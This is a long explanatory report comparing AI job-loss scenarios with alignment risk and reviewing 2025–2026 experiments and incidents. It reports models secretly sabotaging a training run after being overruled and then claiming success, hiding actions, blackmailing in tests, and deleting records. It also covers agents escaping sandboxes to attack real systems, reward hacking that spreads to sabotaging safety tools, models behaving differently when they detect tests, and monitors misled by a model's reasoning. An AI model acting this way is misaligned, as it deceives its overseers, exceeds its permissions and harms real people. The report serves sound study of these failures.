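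NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes three scenarios for the US economy from a group that includes the economists Anton Korinek and Charles Jones. In the modest scenario, unemployment in 2030 is 3.9%, up from 3.8% at the start. In the substantial scenario, it reaches 4.5% among workers in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office jobs. In the extreme scenario, AI automates about half of all cognitive work, and unemployment reaches 17.9% in those occupations and 11.9% overall. The scenarios are not forecasts. When Anthropic asked nearly 11,000 US adults in August what they expected, the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

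Employment data to mid-2026 look most like the modest scenario, but they can't rule out the others, because even the extreme scenario could start with a few years of slow hiring. Serious harm to one age group could also go unnoticed in the modest scenario, since an economy-wide unemployment rate of 3.9% doesn't show who is out of work.

In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, which began in April, more than a third of respondents put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60%. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own. The payroll data suggest that junior workers are more vulnerable, but so far not through losing jobs they already have, because young people in exposed jobs were not leaving them at a higher rate.

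The gap has not grown faster as AI has improved. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, growing by nearly half a percentage point a month, and then grew slightly more slowly, by another four points in the next 11 months. In those 11 months, METR's 50% time horizon for the best models rose from a few hours to at least 16. If AI were the main cause and employers responded quickly, the gap should probably have widened faster. But employers may take a year or more to change their hiring plans, in which case the effect of the 2026 models would hardly show in data that end in June.

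## The argument that alignment matters more than job loss

So far, AI's effects on employment look small for the economy as a whole, though they may be serious for young people in exposed jobs. Someone who thinks alignment matters more can accept all of this. The claim is that the same systems bring a risk of a much larger harm, which nobody could undo afterwards. The argument has four premises:

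1. General AI systems will get wide access to computers, money and private data before they are expert at most things.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
3. These systems will help to build and align their successors, so a fault in one generation can carry over to the next.
4. Governments can compensate people for lost jobs or reverse the losses, but they may not be able to reverse a loss of control over AI.

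If all four are true, aligning weak AGI seems to deserve more attention than protecting people from job losses. This argument is a reconstruction, because no single author seems to set out the whole of it in this form. It also assumes that more work on alignment would reduce the risk. If nobody can make progress on a problem, working on it is a poor use of effort, even if the problem is enormous.

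### Who holds the premises

The *AI 2027* scenario comes closest to making the whole argument. In a video summary by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, companies start to replace programmers, analysts and designers with a cheap AI system, the stock market soars, and people protest across the United States. The narrator calls this "just a sideshow" to events inside the leading AI company, where a system called Agent-4 starts planning to give its successor Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Because the scenario is fictional, it illustrates the argument's premises but doesn't show that they are true.

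The premise about wide access is the easiest to accept. Morris and colleagues expected people to give a system more autonomy on the tasks it does well, even if the system is mediocre overall. At Anthropic, AI agents already work several hours for every hour an employee works.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, and Paul Christiano both think that training does not reliably give a model the goals its developers intend. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Training rewards whatever gets a good score, and a model can get one by doing what its developers want or by producing something that only looks right. If the grader can't tell the difference, training strengthens both behaviours.

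*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which this gets worse in stages. Agent-2 tries to do what people ask, but it flatters them. Agent-3 lies to hide poor results, though it doesn't treat people as opponents. Agent-4 deliberately misleads its developers.

Supporters of the argument and some optimists agree that AI will help align its successors. The blogger thezvi expects that AI systems able to do all of the research will produce results that become more misaligned with each development cycle. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, sees AI's involvement in the research as the best chance of solving alignment.

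The last premise combines two claims, that loss of control would be irreversible and that job losses are reversible, and different people defend them. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The claim that job losses are reversible relies on ordinary economic policies, such as unemployment benefits and retraining, and is somewhat too optimistic. A graduate who can't get a first job may earn less for many years, and compensation depends on a government choosing to pay it. Job losses could also become permanent if people lost the political power that comes from being needed at work, which is part of the worry about gradual disempowerment.

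### Whether a weak system could do lasting harm

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems with human-like skills could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, because there could be so many of them. He was answering an objection similar to the one that weak AGI couldn't do much lasting damage.

Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training can therefore use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. If training takes C operations and each copy needs r operations a second, the number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is

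N = C / (r × 31.5 million)

because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. If C is 10³⁰ and r is 10¹⁴, for example, N is about 320 million. Karnofsky's own estimate was several hundred million copies. He thought that a population of hostile AI systems roughly as large as humanity's would be a threat to civilisation, even if each was no cleverer than a person.

The number depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. In *AI 2027*, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers working at normal speed. That is far below Karnofsky's figure, though it covers only one company. Recent systems also use a lot of computing on long tasks. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each freelance project on the Remote Labor Index, so running hundreds of millions of such agents all year would be expensive.

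Running many copies of an AI helps more with unreliability than with missing abilities. Suppose that breaking into a well-defended network takes 50 steps, and an AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time. A single attempt has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 55% with ten independent attempts and above 99.9% with a hundred. However, copies of one model tend to fail at the same steps, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If the model can't do one of the steps, extra copies don't help.

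Karnofsky's argument also assumes human-like skills, which is a higher standard than weak AGI, so it only partly answers the objection. A weak AGI that was poor at planning, physical work and long projects would probably struggle to take over the world, however many copies were running. It could still do great damage in a field where it excelled, such as hacking. It could also do lasting harm by passing its faults to a much more capable successor.

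### The plan to use AI for alignment research

Leike described the hopeful version of this process in 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He reasoned that a permanent solution to alignment might be beyond human ability, but that people might not need to find one themselves. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that works. Here it means an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

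OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the podcast AXRP, the team aimed to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

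The team aimed for human level because a much weaker system would not help much, and people could not easily check the work of a much stronger one. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because judging work is easier than producing it in many fields, including alignment research. Delegating office work to AI saves time for the same reason.

Superalignment's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. A model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, much as people would have to supervise an AI smarter than they are. GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which was much better than its supervisor but well below what it could do when trained on correct answers.

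The team lasted less than a year. According to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*, Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 over its safety priorities. Sutskever left in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The four-year deadline would have been July 2027.

Leike moved to Anthropic and has continued to work on automated alignment research there, so the plan has outlasted the team. Some early results are encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems try to improve a model's behaviour. The systems proposed training methods and data, the best of which significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure while largely preserving the model's general ability. Public benchmarks already measure many such failures, including deception, flattery and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

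Using benchmarks made the experiment possible but limits what its results can prove. A benchmark for deception measures only the kinds of deception its designers thought of. An automated researcher could lower the score by removing the model's tendency to deceive, or by teaching the model to recognise the kinds of question that appear in benchmarks. The second outcome might be worse than doing nothing, because the model could still deceive people without the benchmark detecting it.

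The plan therefore depends on trusting the first system in the chain. If that system is honest but makes mistakes, people can check its work and still save time. If it has goals of its own, it could do excellent research on most problems but leave a flaw in the research that would expose those goals. Experts can check a mathematical proof line by line, but a claim that a new training method removes deception is much harder to check, because a deceptive model might pass the same tests as an honest one.

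This doesn't make the plan circular, because the first system only has to do honest research under supervision, which is a lower standard than being safe with unlimited power. Developers could also have models from different companies check one another's work, though models that learned from similar data may share some faults. If people do more alignment research themselves beforehand, they will be better at judging what the AI produces.

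A simple formula shows what the optimists and pessimists disagree about. Suppose that the size of a fault is f₀ in the first system, and that each generation multiplies it by r when it trains the next. After n generations the fault is

fₙ = f₀ × rⁿ

After ten generations, 11% of the fault is left if r is 0.8, but the fault is six times as large if r is 1.2. Leike's optimism amounts to a belief that r will be below 1, while thezvi expects it to be above 1. Nobody has measured r, and real faults would not grow or shrink this smoothly. But the formula shows why small differences in how well each system checks the next could matter a lot, especially if many generations follow quickly.

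### Christiano's lectures

In three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano made the most prominent recent case for treating loss of control as the top priority. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, and led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September but gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

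In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano's main claim is that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

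His argument starts with recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could soon speed up progress greatly. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he pointed to mathematics, where he thinks AI made more progress in October than people had made in the previous decade. He expects somewhat similar progress in machine learning, though the field is messier and depends more on computing power. If the trend since 2018 continues for another four years, he said, there could be billions of AI systems that think far faster than the best humans and outperform them at everything.

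According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he also said that AI's success rate on a Center for AI Safety test of freelance work had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. The test is presumably the Remote Labor Index, on which the best published score in mid-2026 was 15.8%. If the newer figure of 40% is right, it matters at least as much for freelancers as for alignment.

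Speed alone would not cause a takeover. Christiano thinks AI systems would attempt one because current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will sometimes cheat to get them. A sufficiently capable system could get the highest score by taking control of the scoring, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. He compares this with the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and took over the computers running it. In his view, the agents followed most of the steps of a takeover attempt but did not come to see people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

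Christiano doesn't think anyone has a dependable fix. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he expects RLHF, his own invention, to break down at some point. He puts his own organisation's chance of success nearer 10% than 50%. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution while rapidly improving themselves, which is essentially Leike's plan with much less time to check each step.

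| Date | What Christiano estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if companies do not slow down | About a third |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% |

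He calls any such number a subjective opinion, since there is no model or set of similar past events to calculate it from. His estimate for one year seems to have more than doubled in two months, although he may not have meant the same event each time. His two main reasons for the change are the mathematics results and METR's report on Anthropic. The second is open to dispute, because OpenAI's data showed a much smaller acceleration.

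Other researchers disagree about the odds of the rapid progress that Christiano fears. In a discussion with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past all human experts before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's AI systems mostly behave well. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both thought rapid self-improvement before then was likely enough to need a serious plan.

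Infobae also reports a comment by the news site Gizmodo that some AI safety organisations raise money, which is easier when the danger seems urgent, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Christiano does lead such an organisation. But when he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

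Most of his case is about superintelligence. It supports the claim about weak AGI only if the way companies align today's systems affects later ones. That seems likely if today's systems do the research, but less so if developers replace current methods entirely before superintelligence arrives. Christiano recommends slowing down now, until companies have better security and ways to manage the risk. He worries that if a company waits until it has a dangerous system, it will find it hard to stop, because another country could steal the system and continue developing it.

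### Whether people would correct faults in use

Engineers make most products safer by using them, finding faults and fixing them, and AI may become safer in the same way. People noticed the Hugging Face attack and stopped it, and Christiano describes the harms from this and similar incidents as "very small-scale". Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that developers can often reduce a fault once they have a way to measure it.

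This process works only if faults become visible. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. Christiano adds that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the safety team sees fewer lies from Agent-3 and can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

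Developers also need time to investigate faults. Agent-4 and its copies do a year's worth of research in a week, so if the safety team took a month to investigate a fault, they would do about four years' worth in that time. This is an extreme case from a fictional scenario, but even at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, each model would be in use for half as long before a successor replaced it.

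Finally, a company has to be willing to act on what it finds. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks this summer to improve security and run more tests, which Rodriguez calls admirable and expensive. She adds that competitors can win a company's customers while it waits. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

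A serious incident would not necessarily be irreversible, either. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi lists several ways an AI that seized control of its own scoring might stop there. It might have no further use for power once it had its reward, or it might judge that going further was too risky. People might also notice in time. He thinks many of those who disagree with Christiano do so because they doubt that such an incident could grow until it was irreversible.

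The objection is fairly strong for faults that show up early and cause limited harm, as most have so far. It is much weaker for faults that a model conceals, or that appear only once a system is powerful enough to resist correction. If weak AGI lasts for years rather than months, developers will also see far more failures that they can survive and study.

### Comparing the size of the two harms

A rough calculation shows how likely a loss of control has to be before it outweighs job losses. Call the total welfare of everyone on Earth for one year a "world-year". Suppose job losses reduce world welfare by 5% for ten years, after which the economy recovers. The total reduction is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 world-years. Suppose also that a loss of control permanently destroys everything people value. Counting only the first 50 years, the reduction is 50 world-years. Under these assumptions, a loss of control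 outweighs the job losses in expectation if its probability is above 0.5 / 50 = 1%.

If the job losses are certain and the loss of control has probability p, the expected harms are equal when

50p = 0.5

so p is 1%. Above that, the loss of control is the larger expected harm. More generally, the threshold is

p\* = (d × L) / (s × T)

where d is the share of welfare lost through job losses, L is the number of years they last, s is the share of welfare lost if people lose control of AI, and T is the number of years counted. The table changes one assumption at a time.

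| Assumption | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 1% |
| Count 10 years of lost control instead of 50 | 5% |
| Count 500 years | 0.1% |
| Loss of control destroys half of welfare instead of all of it | 2% |
| Value each year 3% less than the year before | About 1.7% |
| Job losses cost 1% of welfare for 10 years | 0.2% |
| Job losses cost 5% of welfare for 50 years | 5% |
| Job losses cost 20% of welfare for 50 years | 20% |

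A young adult today can expect to live roughly fifty more years, so the result doesn't depend on giving great weight to distant generations. The original figure for job losses is also fairly high compared with the shortfall in the US payroll data, which was less than 0.8% of the workforce.

Christiano's September estimate of 15% over three years gives an expected loss of 7.5 world-years, or 15 times the figure for job loss. The median respondent to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, which gives 5 world-years. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.1% gets only 0.05 world-years and should worry more about jobs than alignment.

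These numbers compare whole problems, but a government or a charity needs to know how much its effort would achieve. Suppose that a given budget could remove a share a of the harm from job losses, or a share b of the risk of losing control. Spending it on alignment is better when

b × p × 50 > a × 0.5

so the threshold becomes (a/b) × 1%.

| Harm from job losses removed | Risk of losing control removed | Threshold probability |
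|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 1% | 20% |

In the last row, even someone who accepted Christiano's 15% would do more good by spending the money on workers. The argument for alignment seems weakest here, because nobody has a good estimate of b. Christiano gives his own organisation low odds of success, which suggests that any one research project may well fail, though a project with a 10% chance of solving most of the problem would still be extremely valuable. Work on weak AGI may also affect only part of the total risk. If a fifth of Christiano's 15% comes from faults that weak systems pass on, the relevant probability is 3%.

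A harm doesn't have to be certain to deserve priority. People insure their houses although most never burn down. Some people would still reject this kind of calculation because job losses are already happening, whereas an AI takeover is speculative. But to put the risk of losing control below 1%, a person has to be more than 99% sure it won't happen, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify that much confidence while researchers disagree so widely.

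The comparison with insurance has limits, since insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past records and no such records exist for AI takeovers. Arguments that depend on multiplying a tiny, invented probability by the value of an enormous future also deserve distrust. The original figures avoid most of this problem because they count only 50 years and require a probability of one in a hundred.

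Job losses are also less certain than the objection assumes. The hiring gap among young workers is real, but how much of it AI caused is still disputed, and a 5% loss of world welfare for ten years is a guess. Certainty matters more when deciding what to do. Governments have decades of experience with unemployment benefits, wage subsidies and retraining, including programmes that failed, so they can estimate *a* much better than anyone can estimate *b*.

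## Experiments and incidents: do current systems act as intended?

Current AI models usually do what people ask, but some of the exceptions are serious. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into real organisations' computers during tests. In experiments, some models have also sabotaged work they objected to and hidden what they did. Training has reduced many of these behaviours, but it is hard to know by how much because models often recognise that they are in a test.

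These failures are of four kinds, and each needs a different fix:

- Ordinary error: the model misunderstands its situation, for example by mistaking a real company for a fictional one.
- Overstepping: the model gets around a restriction, or goes beyond what it was asked to do, in order to finish a task.
- Reward hacking: the model scores well on its training or test measure by means its designers did not intend.
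- Pursuit of a hidden goal: the model works towards something its developers and users do not want, and conceals this from them.

Paul Christiano's argument about an AI takeover starts from reward hacking. In a model that helps to align its successors, a hidden goal would be more dangerous than reward hacking, because the model could spoil the research without anyone noticing.

### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

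The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. It tested 16 leading models from several companies as email agents in simulated businesses, where they could send messages without human approval (The Decoder). In one scenario, the model read emails showing that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In other scenarios, models lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal company secrets (Fortune, 2025).

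The 96% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic limited the models' choices so that a model could hardly reach its goal without doing harm. In a variation where Claude first considered whether the scenario was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded the scenario was a test.

The models in that study are now old. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported much less misbehaviour from newer Claude models in the blackmail scenarios. But when Lynch and colleagues searched for other kinds of failure in models from six companies, they found several.

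In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to train a model in a way that would weaken its ability to report on its own internal states. Messages in the workspace showed that Gemini had objected to this and that the project lead had overruled it. Gemini took a file required for the training run and replaced it with one containing only zeros. The run then appeared to work but changed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only after the lead asked direct questions.

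Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once, and the other ten models never did. But every model interfered without permission in at least two runs, usually by pausing the work or changing files and then telling the team. Interfering openly is still overstepping, but it is much less dangerous than secret sabotage because people can reverse it.

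Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot rule it out, since a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16% (at 95% confidence). The comparison between models is a little unfair, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also supplied the motive, since they wrote the messages in which Gemini read about its own earlier objections.

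Another scenario tested whether a model would help with fraud. A fictional founder who was closing his start-up asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they would get back. In one run, the model sent notices to 11 investors, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and deleted the record of that payment. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then passed information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warned investors after he had told it to stop.

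The first of these runs doesn't fit any of the four kinds of failure well. GPT-5.5 did what its user wanted, but presumably not what OpenAI wanted. Making models more obedient would worsen this problem, while making them more willing to act on their own judgement could produce more runs like the third.

### How learning to cheat can spread

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic paper from November 2025, suggests that reward hacking can have effects well beyond the task where it happens. When a model cheats on a programming exercise, the immediate effect is bad code, and the developer can fix the exercise.

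The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding exercises where those cheats worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but its other behaviour got worse at the same time. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, without being trained to do any of these things. In one test, it was asked to write code for detecting reward hacking and tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time.

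One explanation is that being rewarded for cheating taught the model that it was the kind of system that breaks rules. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, which supports this explanation. Ordinary safety training was less successful, because it made the model behave well in conversations but left some of the misbehaviour when the model worked as an agent.

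The experiment shows that a hidden goal could develop from reward hacking without anyone intending it. Developers therefore have a good reason to remove exercises that reward cheating, even if the cheating itself does no harm. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose exercises vulnerable to them.

### Training against scheming

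In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to secretly withhold or distort information. They taught the models principles against these "covert actions" and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

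Training reduced covert actions roughly thirtyfold, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers edited the models' reasoning to strengthen or remove this suspicion, and found that models took fewer covert actions when they suspected a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

The Claude Opus 4 blackmail results illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose that a model commits blackmail 55% of the time when it believes a scenario is real and 6.5% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the measured rate is

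0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 6.5% ≈ 45%

If a newer version suspects it is being tested in 90% of runs, the measured rate falls to about 11%, even though the model's behavior outside tests would be unchanged. In this example, test awareness alone could reduce the rate by at most a factor of about 8.5, so it seems unlikely to explain all of OpenAI and Apollo's result.

Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which recognised about half of its tests, have made this problem worse. Awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour, though. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in four of the eight where it did not. There were too few runs to show a difference in either direction.

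### AI systems that do alignment research

Results from automated alignment research are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten faults in a smaller model, one at a time, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the score to choose what to try next. They worked for up to 48 hours.

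Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would get 0.75. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two benchmarks have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the model had really changed.

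The top method for each of the ten faults improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly reduced the faults in longer simulated conversations too. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods that agents developed with only one did not carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The test favored the agents because the researchers could not see how their methods performed and revise them, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The AI was also not vastly cheaper per project. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $960, excluding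 the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

Most of the models had only two to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and leading models are generally much larger. In a smaller trial with a leading model, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples were enough to bring that version close to the released version's scores on the ten faults. Nobody measured other faults, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could align a model in general.

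Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. An automated monitor found these cases because it could compare the agents' code with clear rules. That would be harder for a vague question, such as whether a new model is safe.

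*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research on such questions could fail even if every AI system involved was honest. The findings could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI noticed, leading developers to wrongly believe that their next model was aligned. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing faults that existing benchmarks can measure, so their results are much better evidence that AI can repair known faults than that it can find unknown ones.

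### What companies' risk ratings say

AI companies publish assessments of the risk from their own models. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models of that summer would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far but sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. METR later agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

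Better alignment does not necessarily mean lower risk. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models, and people used it with less supervision. If a new model takes harmful actions half as often in a given situation but faces that situation four times as often, the number of harmful actions doubles.

A model can be rated low for catastrophic risk and still cause smaller incidents. But the ratings depend on tests done before release. After reviewing Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe.

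### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the largest known incident, from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

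METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The best explanation is therefore reward hacking combined with overstepping on a very large scale. The cooperation is alarming, but agents that were all trying to score well could have cooperated without a secret long-term plan.

OpenAI has had other incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported unauthorised edits and hundreds of thousands of data queries by OpenAI's agents, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

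Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This was another case of overstepping, but OpenAI found it before the public could use the model.

### Claude and the real internet

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open.

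The three models responded differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, which had the same name as its fictional target. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software online, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
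- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and at first concluded that it was a copy. It broke into a company's systems, but stopped when it realised that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed everything was simulated. It also saw some sign that more advanced models behaved better. In September, Anthropic withdrew its explanation of the incidents and weakened the case that more advanced models behaved better.

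Researchers restarted the models from different points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were hints that it lacked permission.

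Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is weak evidence that it concealed something. But it did not try to hide its actions, and Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the task.

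The biased reasoning also misled one of the AI monitors that Anthropic uses to detect misconduct. This monitor reads a model's written reasoning, and in a later trial Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the attack as only a simulation. The monitor caught the other incidents. An AI checker can therefore make the same mistake as the AI it checks, much as the critics of automated alignment research fear.

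Newer models do better, but still not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might do so less often on the real internet.

### Later disclosures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran tests in which it gave models internet access, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, and that they affected real people and organisations. If the other 79 runs used other models, those models did so in only one. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been unusually reckless, which fits Anthropic's own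 tests. AISI gave the models internet access deliberately, so these cases are harder to blame on a faulty set-up.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed other incidents, outside hacking tests, in which Claude had submitted forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw, and got around access restrictions. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the earlier attacks, with minimal effects on the outside world.

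Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model submitted a false tip there. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that police found the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* (NDTV Profit) reports that Claude agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

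These cases are trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but in some ways they are more relevant to weak AGI, because filling in forms is ordinary office work. An employee who invented a witness statement when asked to try out a website would probably lose their job.

### Which kind of failure each case supports

The table gives the most likely explanation for each case. Some cases fit more than one kind of failure, and the evidence about why a model behaved as it did is never complete.

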